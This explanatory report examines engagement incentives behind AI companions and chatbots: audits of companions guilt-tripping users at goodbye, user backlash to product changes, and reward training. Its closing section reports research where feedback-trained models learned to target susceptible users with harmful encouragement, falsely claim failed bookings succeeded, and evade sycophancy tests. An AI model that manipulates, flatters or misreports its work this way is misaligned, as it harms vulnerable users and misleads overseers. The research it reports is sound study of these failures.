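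The cost of each reply may not fall as fast as the price of computing, because companies can spend the savings on larger models, longer memories, voice or video. Companion makers have a particular reason to do this, since these features might make a character feel more like a real companion.

### What happens at the goodbye

A company that makes money from use may try to increase it by designing its companions to object when users leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how often this happens, whether it increases use and how it might hurt the company.

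People can close a chatbot app without saying goodbye, but in three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in some of the longest, so the most engaged users give companies the most chances to intervene before they leave.

The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played a user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

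| App | Manipulative replies | Carried adverts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 43%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, demanding an answer and describing the character physically holding the user back.

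The two apps with the highest rates carried adverts, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. Six apps are too few to show whether advertising encourages the behaviour. The audit also couldn't show that anyone had designed it deliberately. Users write many of the characters on these platforms, and a model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clinging lover without further instruction. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies in 200 attempts, which suggests that a company can avoid them.

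### Does clinging work?

To measure the effect, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. People could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

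| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
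| Pleads that it exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer, but none seems to have done so by making the chat more enjoyable. The hint kept people by making them curious. The other replies mostly provoked people into answering back, and anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the user replied politely, as they might to a person. A company that counted these messages as engagement would be including users who were trying to leave.

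The replies that sounded needy or controlling made people much more inclined to leave the app, and more inclined to warn others about it and to say that the company deserved to be sued. The hint had no measurable effect on any of these, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. If customers punish manipulation, they seem to punish only the cruder kinds. The hint also gained more than twice as many extra messages as any of the needy or controlling replies.

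This rough calculation assumes that a company's profit rises in proportion to the number of messages users send. If the hint had its full effect every night, someone who usually sends 20 messages a day would send about 17% more, and the company would gain unless the hint drove away more than about one in seven of these users. Pleading would add 3.5%, so the company would earn less if pleading drove away more than one in thirty. For users who send 200 messages a day, the percentage gains are ten times smaller, and the company would break even if it lost about one in sixty with the hint or one in 290 with pleading. A company that understood these figures would train its characters to stop pleading, particularly with its heaviest users, and might keep the hint.

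Under a flat subscription, neither tactic makes much sense unless longer conversations make users more likely to renew. The extra messages cost money without adding revenue, and the company would risk some cancellations.

The calculation assumes that the effect lasts, but nobody in these experiments heard the hint more than once. By the tenth night, users might have learned that the companion rarely has anything important to say, much as Facebook users seem to have learned to ignore pointless notifications. How many users would leave is just as uncertain, because intending to leave an imaginary app is much easier than leaving a companion after a year.

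Longer relationships may also make guilt more effective. In the experiment, guilt explained none of the extra use, but participants had known the character for only 15 minutes. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes, but that is weak evidence about relationships that last for months.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. Participants described companions that coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. Some companions begged for love or started sexual conversations that the user didn't want. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide.

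A threat like that would drive many new customers away, but users who feel responsible for a character may stay. If so, such tactics could help a company keep its longest-standing users, and experiments on people new to the character would not detect this effect.

Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. Interviews with users also can't establish why a companion behaved as it did. Chen and Hiniker emphasise the companies' need for profit, but according to De Freitas's figures, possessiveness is bad for business with new users, so some of it may persist because the companies haven't controlled their characters well.

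### What the law adds to the cost

One seriously harmed user can cost a company far more than it earns from thousands of contented ones. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The Kentucky Attorney General also sued Character Technologies and its two founders, so the people who build a companion may face claims as well as the firm. Pennsylvania's Department of State and medical board sued the company in 2026.

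New York and California have also passed laws on AI companions. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a similar safety procedure and to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

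New York's maximum penalty is about $450,000 a month, or 8.5% of Character.AI's revenue in its best month. That would hurt, but the company might be able to bear it. A single Californian can sue for $1,000, which is more than Character.AI would earn from an average user in 300 years, even at its peak. Private lawsuits could therefore make some kinds of use unprofitable if many people brought them.

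Neither law limits how long adults can talk to a companion, and someone who has chatted for three hours may take little notice of a reminder. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Both laws therefore raise the cost of letting a vulnerable user come to harm much more than the cost of holding an ordinary user's attention. The cheapest response may be to exclude the users most likely to sue, as Character.AI did when it barred minors from open-ended chats, and to keep the product much the same for everyone else.

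Regulators have acted against a milder form of emotional bait. Chen and Hiniker describe how dating apps tried to get users to return or subscribe with teasers saying that someone liked them. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a permanent order against Match Group that restricted deceptive advertising and required simpler cancellation. A companion that hints at a secret when a user logs off is similar, but a regulator might find it harder to prove that a fictional character had nothing to say.

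### What the users were worth

The sale of Character.AI tested what buyers would pay for its engagement. Before its bankruptcy, the company approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it couldn't use (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The company's banker said that lawsuits and regulation had put bidders off.

On 2 December 2026, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its app, brand and models in a bankruptcy auction, with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash and that the bidder, backed by an investment fund, had first offered $10 million.

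The sale includes the chat histories as well as the app. Character.AI has about 21 million American accounts, but more than 2 million of them belong to minors and will not transfer. Even if the foreign accounts, the brand and the models were worth nothing, the buyer would be paying at most about $1.70 per American adult account.

Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, without the app or its users. *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney also budgeted $180 million for the company's staff. That is more than five times the winning bid for the platform. A buyer could expect the staff to build something profitable, while the users came with high computing costs and legal risks. The users would presumably have fetched a higher price if the company had been healthy.

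The sale contract also left the legal risk largely with the buyer. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders did not count state investigations as a serious problem with the business. It also omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for anyone taking over the platform and its data. By December, 42 attorneys general had objected, arguing that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. The court has not yet approved the sale, and its hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

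Smirks and Pangs says it will keep the platform running and maintain its safety and privacy standards. If it gets approval, its cash payment will equal only about three months of Character.AI's recent losses. It will have little investment to recover, but it will soon need to spend less on each user or earn more from them. It could accept losing many free users, having paid so little for each account, and keep the app running for subscribers. Or it could show more adverts and sell more extras to everyone who stays.

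## What happened when companies made AI products less engaging?

People who tell a researcher they would leave an app may not actually leave, so it helps to look at what users did when a company changed a product they relied on. Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI have each removed something that held their users' attention. OpenAI also promised to close one app if most of its users didn't come to endorse it. These are rough tests of demand, because other things changed at the same time and the companies published little about who left.

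### Replika's erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Replika companions began changing the subject when users flirted with them. Luka, Replika's owner, had removed erotic role-play without warning the subscribers who paid for it.

On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content on the app. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats the removal as a response to that order, which threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Tong (2023) reports in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, denied that the two were connected and said she wanted to set safety standards.

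Luka stood to lose subscription revenue. Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid about $70 a year for a subscription, and roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company had encouraged sexual content once it realised that this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed his account, and Rodichev was running another chatbot company by then.

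De Freitas and his co-authors collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users on Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023. Negative posts per day rose from 23 before the change to 141 after it. Positive posts per day also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting much more, so the share of negative posts is a better guide. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it barely changed over the same weeks of 2022.

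In the same paper, 120 Replika users rated how they would feel if their companion and various other things ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale of mourning, they averaged 64 for their companion, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected to be about as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing the companion. Grief seems to distinguish losing a companion from losing other software, at least for the devoted users who answered a survey on a Replika forum.

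On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were" (TweakTown, *Erotic roleplay AI chatbot users get sexually charged conversations back*). New customers still got a companion without erotic role-play. Kuyda had said that only a small portion of people used the app for it (Business Insider, 2023).

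Luka lifted the restriction for customers who were already attached and kept it for everyone else. It could have compared how long the two groups stayed, but it doesn't appear to have published any such figures, and long-standing users would probably have stayed longer than newcomers anyway.

Users' grief doesn't show whether they were better off with the feature. People may grieve the loss of a habit they wish they had never formed, just as they grieve the loss of a good relationship. The forums also give little idea of how many users wanted the change, because people who get what they asked for have little reason to keep posting. Shortly before the removal, some users had complained that their companions were "unbearably sexually aggressive".

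The loss may have done some users good. Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his companion, told Tong he was devastated. While looking for an explanation in online forums, he met a woman mourning her own chatbot, and they began texting. This is one case, but it fits the experiment in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

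GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered users too much. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. So the change was partly a move towards an assistant that people would depend on less. But GPT-5 also differed in other ways, and some users found it less creative and less reliable for work.

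Protests began within hours. Within days, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that paying users could have GPT-4o back and that the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from the first nine days of the protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. The protest was therefore partly about how OpenAI made the change, and offering both models from the start might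 have prevented some of it.

Wu followed the hashtag for eight months and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, or about ten per account. The table shows the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o in the 22,879 posts that included one. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
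| The style or quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider ethical or public concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another company's model. Lai also found few stories of people leaving. Some users believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o, so no rival could offer them the same one. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Customers who feel this way can only discipline a company by complaining, because if they left they would lose the companion they want to keep.

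On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so the number could be several times higher. Even if it was only 100,000, the number of accounts in Wu's collection is about 6% of that, so most GPT-4o users apparently posted nothing of their own under the hashtag.

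The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. After August, only paying users could select it in ChatGPT, but OpenAI gave the figure as a share of all users. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. From September, ChatGPT could also switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, which made GPT-4o less useful to the people most attached to it. Other users may have stayed with the newer model only because it was the default.

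OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests, but it credits the protesters' feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also now lets users choose a friendly style and adjust how warm ChatGPT is. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational on 22 January, a week before it announced GPT-4o's retirement. A small group of protesters may have helped change how ChatGPT talks to everyone. Users who didn't protest may have wanted the same change, since most participants in Kirk's trial preferred a moderately warm chatbot.

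OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-4o. Some users tried to rebuild it through the developer access OpenAI still sold. They clearly wanted the model badly, but that doesn't mean it was good for them.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those users to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also introduced age checks and planned to let teenagers make videos and stories with the characters instead.

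Character.AI's ban on children talking to its chatbots followed lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025), so it isn't evidence that customers demanded a less engaging product. It could still have shown how use changes when a company removes its most absorbing feature for one group of users.

The company doesn't appear to have published figures for teenagers' use before and after the ban. Around 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, or about 2 million people, were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The real number may have been higher, because young people could easily sign up with a false age, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). If some teenagers kept chatting on accounts that gave an adult's age, the company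 would record fewer minors and more adults without much change in who was using its product.

Character.AI also gave up less than it seems. It was losing money on its average user, so ending chats with minors may have saved money as well as reducing its legal risk. Bot Mutiny reports that its chief executive told the court the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", so the ban can't be the main reason for its later bankruptcy.

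Some teenagers objected to losing access or features. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, quotes one user who said the app had helped their mental health until it shut them out as a minor. Others accepted that the company should block sexual material but thought it had gone too far by also removing emotional support and creative writing. They had reason to want some protection, since another user said a character had continued using sexual language after they told it they were underage.

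These teenagers wanted a safer companion, but the company gave them none. A rival could offer them one, but it would take on the same legal risk for customers who have little money to spend. Parents might pay for a safer companion, though none of these sources reports that Character.AI gained customers by becoming stricter with children.

### Sora's six-month promise

OpenAI's Sora app was a feed of short AI-generated videos that users could make and share, rather than a companion, but OpenAI promised to judge it by something close to reflective endorsement. When the app launched at the end of September 2025, Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users should look back over six months and feel that their lives were better than they would have been without it. If they didn't, OpenAI would overhaul the app, and close it if that failed. He acknowledged that the app could become addictive and said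 OpenAI would periodically check its effect on users' mood and wellbeing.

The promise left a lot undefined. Users can't easily know how the past six months would have gone without an app. OpenAI could have found out by giving some people access later than others and comparing the two groups. Altman also didn't say whether people who had quit would count. If they didn't, the app could meet his standard because its unhappy users had left. A bare majority would be enough, even if the app made the other 49% much worse off.

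The Decoder pointed out that Sora had many of the features that critics blame for compulsive use of other apps, including heavy personalisation and quick feedback. It reached a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had. Downloads peaked at more than 3 million in November, then fell by nearly two thirds to about 1.1 million in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Is OpenAI Pulling The Plug On 'Creepy' App Sora?*.

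On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The company appears never to have published results from the six-month test or the wellbeing checks. The app was about a week short of six months old at the time of the announcement, so even its first users could not yet look back on a full six months.

Sora's demand for computing power explains its closure better than the promise does. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora used a lot of computing power when OpenAI was short of it. Altman told employees that closing Sora would free resources for the company's next models, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App*. Sora also earned little from the credits it sold for making videos. This is weak evidence that few users valued it highly, since some of those who did would presumably have paid more.

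The fall in downloads is harder to interpret because downloads count new users, so they don't show how many existing users stayed or whether those users were glad they did. MacRumors says interest fell partly because OpenAI stopped people from making videos of celebrities without consent. The novelty probably wore off too, as some of the appeal of the warmer chatbots did in Kirk's trial.

Sora's feed used familiar techniques for holding attention and failed within six months, which gives some support to the optimistic view of the market. But a feed that was cheaper to run might have survived with the same number of users, whether or not they felt better off.

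### Loud minorities and quiet majorities

Even if everyone who posted on the Replika forums in those two months had objected, they would have been about 0.2% of Replika's users, or 1.5% of the number who paid. A company that judges a change by the complaints it receives can easily misjudge what most users think.

Suppose a company with a million users makes its companion less clingy, which upsets the 2% who are deeply attached and slightly benefits everyone else. If one in ten of the upset users posts a complaint and one in ten thousand of the others posts thanks, the company will receive 2,000 complaints and 98 messages of thanks. Complaints will outnumber thanks by about twenty to one, even though the change helped 98% of users.

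The protesters could still be right. If each attached user loses something worth $50 and each of the others gains 50 cents, the losses come to $1 million and the gains to only $490,000. To compare these, the company would have to know how much each group would value the change on reflection, which it couldn't learn from the complaints or the silence. According to a forum post about an MIT Media Lab paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, users' distress depends less on the technical change than on how they interpret it. The same change might therefore cause much less protest if the company explained it well.

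The companies' responses tracked revenue more closely than how upset users were. Replika and OpenAI restored the old version for existing or paying customers. Character.AI did not restore chats for its teenage users, who were also upset but were a legal risk and probably brought in little revenue. Paying customers still had limited power, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o once few people were choosing it.

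None of these companies clearly gained users through restraint. OpenAI comes closest, because ChatGPT kept growing after the company withdrew GPT-4o, from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to about 900 million by the following March. But ChatGPT was already growing quickly, and OpenAI improved it in many other ways over those months. Facebook's test of sending fewer notifications remains better evidence that restraint can win people over, because Facebook changed only one thing and ran the test for months.

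OpenAI could now run a similar test with ChatGPT's warmth settings. It could ask users to choose a setting for the coming month, then ask them later whether they were glad of the choice. This way, OpenAI would also hear from users who never post about ChatGPT.

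## What do training signals reward?

Complaints and cancellations reach a company only after it has released a model. Users' wishes have a larger influence earlier, through preference training.

### How preference training works

A developer starts with a language model that can already write sensible replies. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and someone chooses the better one. Once the developer has many thousands of these choices, it trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts which one people will choose. The standard formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

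chance that people choose reply A over reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the choices people really made as likely as possible.

The chatbot then writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to read these replies, so a limited number of human choices can shape every conversation the chatbot later has.

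Suppose users describe a quarrel, and the chatbot can either tell them they were right or tell them tactfully that they were partly at fault. On the formula's scale, the flattering reply is 1.8 points more pleasant to read. But it leads them to put off apologising, which leaves them 2 points worse off over the next month. With a beta of 0.5, they count only half of that loss when they rate the replies.

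| When users judge | Flattering reply's lead | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| At once, giving the later cost half its weight | 1.8 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8 | 69% |
| At once, without foreseeing the cost | 1.8 | 86% |
| A month later, giving everything its full weight | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 | 45% |

The flattering reply scores much higher in the first set of ratings (+0.8) but slightly lower in the later judgement (−0.2). A reward model trained on the first set would learn the 0.8 lead but have no data on the later judgement.

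Training then exaggerates the preference. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot departs from its original behaviour. The chatbot then scores highest by multiplying its original odds of flattering by e^(lead/*k*), where *k* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose it originally flattered half the time and *k* is 0.2. A lead of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 55, so the trained chatbot flatters 98% of the time, although 31% of users preferred the other reply. If the developer had used the later judgements, it would flatter 27% of the time.

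### Signals ranked by delay

Developers can use the same method with almost any sign of approval. The signs differ in how soon they arrive and how present bias affects them.

| Signal | When it arrives | How present bias gets in |
|---|---|---|
| A paid rater's choice | Within minutes | The rater won't bear the later costs and may not think of them |
| A thumbs up | Within seconds | The user enjoys the reply now and discounts what it will cost |
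| Continuing the conversation | Within minutes | Carrying on may itself be the impulsive choice |
| Returning the next day | After a day | The user has felt some of the cost but faces the same temptation again |
| Renewing a subscription | After a month or a year | The user may overestimate their future restraint, or put off cancelling |

A longer delay helps less than it might seem. Someone who stays up chatting on Tuesday feels tired on Wednesday morning. But if they open the app again at eleven that night, the next morning's tiredness is again in the future, and they discount it as before. The company records this as a return. Counting returns after thirty days has the same problem, because each return can be another late-night decision. Renewing a subscription is closer to a choice made in advance, though people also renew out of inertia, as the gym members did.

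Slow signals are also harder to learn from, since a renewal doesn't show which of a month's replies mattered.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the reliance on immediate approval "alignment myopia." They point out that recommendation systems had a similar problem. Platforms that had pursued clicks and likes moved to longer-term measures, but mostly chose retention and sustained engagement, which can rise even as users become addicted or their friendships weaken.

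### Chai's experiment

The clearest early record of a companion company training for engagement comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid paying people to compare replies, so they labelled replies based on users' behaviour. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it, and as unengaging if the user stopped or pressed the button for a different reply.

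The researchers trained a small reward model on these labels and left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot wrote four candidates for each reply, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing replies this way made conversations 70% longer in the test with the largest effect.

A thirty-day test compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one. The retention figures are for day 30.

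| What the reward model looked for | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have picked the version with the smallest retention gain.

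This partly supports the optimistic view of the market, since removing replies people disliked was good for business. The results from users' star ratings were similar. About 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that aimed for four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. One that aimed for at least three stars, and so mainly avoided bad replies, made conversations about 10% longer. But Irvine and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were glad they had stayed for thirty days.

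Chai's later goals seem much the same. On its blog, Chai Research calls thirty-day retention its "north star metric" and describes conversation length as an approximation that is easier to measure. *Blending Is All You Need*, a 2024 Chai paper, says that retention may not match what matters, but the measure it adds is the average time each visitor spends. In a 2025 press release published by the American broadcaster WFMJ, the company still presented higher day-30 retention as a benefit of its training methods.

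### Meta's fifteen versions

Character.AI and Replika have disclosed little about how they train their models, but Meta has disclosed much more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed fifteen versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Trained annotators chose the more engaging reply in each pair, and a reward model built from their choices guided most of the training.

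Meta released eight of the versions between the July 2024 launch and April 2025, and tested each against the model it replaced for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much those who chatted used the characters.

Users would probably endorse some of the changes. The share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from over 20% to under 5% in samples of real conversations, and the model lectured people less. But Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether the extra use benefited users. Seven days is also too short to detect the fading appeal of warm models, which took weeks to appear in Kirk's trial.

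Meta also tried training reward models on users' reactions. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on thumbs ratings learned to favour flattery. People rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. Meta therefore used thumbs ratings and whether users continued the conversation only to help select example replies for the model to imitate, and did not train the model directly to maximise either signal.

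Training a model too hard against any reward model can raise its score without increasing use, as happened with Meta's twelfth version. The reward model scored the new version's replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. But real users chatted no more regularly than before, and those who chatted used it 2.9% less. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta then treated any rate above 65% as a warning sign.

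Meta had a commercial reason to notice when its reward model stopped predicting what users would do, and it corrected the problem within a few months. It would have had no such warning if the model had correctly predicted behavior that users later regretted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, on a larger scale. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which about 500 million people used each week through ChatGPT. The new version praised users extravagantly and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

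OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also made other changes, including some to how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

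An invented example shows how a modest change in the mixture can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points above. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.24 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.02 points higher. With the same penalty as before, the chatbot would flatter 52% of the time instead of 23%, though neither signal had changed.

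OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI did not yet have one in its release process |

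OpenAI released the model because users in the trial had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over similar behaviour problems, even when user trials went well.

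In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

Later reporting suggests that a slightly longer-term measure would not have helped. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that people in the trial preferred the flattering version's replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

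Consumer pressure partly succeeded, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days of users mocking it. But the version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and this milder flattery remained for months. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

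### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI describes its aim for ChatGPT as "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people in the April trial also came back more often to a model that OpenAI soon decided was unfit to release.

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the new model, which validated users less and was better at recognising distress, wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In a "code red" memo reported that December, Altman asked for improvements in speed, reliability and personalisation, according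 to Fox Business.

Under a target for daily users, someone who asks one useful question counts as much as someone who talks all evening, so the target is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. OpenAI could meet the target by making ChatGPT faster, more accurate or more flattering, and the target alone gives no reason to prefer speed or accuracy to flattery.

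Competition pushed OpenAI both away from flattery and toward it that year. The company withdrew an excessively flattering model in response to ridicule, then feared losing users and worried that a less flattering model was too cold.

### Manipulating the susceptible few

Training on users' reactions could also produce behaviour that only a few people see, which is harder to notice than flattery that everyone receives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again.

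The researchers first made all the simulated users reward encouragement. Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. The researchers then made only some users reward it and described the rest as independent people who made their own decisions. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

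A small minority is enough because the model can give different replies to different people. Suppose encouragement raises ratings by one point among the susceptible 2% of users and lowers them by one point among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points (0.98 − 0.02). Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02 points, a tiny gain with no offsetting loss in ratings.

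This could defeat several of the ways a market might correct a bad product. Most customers would have a good experience and say so, and reviewers would probably see the sensible version. Retention wouldn't fall, and might rise slightly. People exposed the April update by posting absurd examples of its praise, but they couldn't have done that if it had flattered only those who believed it.

Standard tests may miss the behaviour too. Models trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, which did little to reduce the harm but improved some test scores. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but not in one where the chatbot booked travel. The original training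 had taught the chatbot to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and training on the filtered data taught it to talk users out of booking instead.

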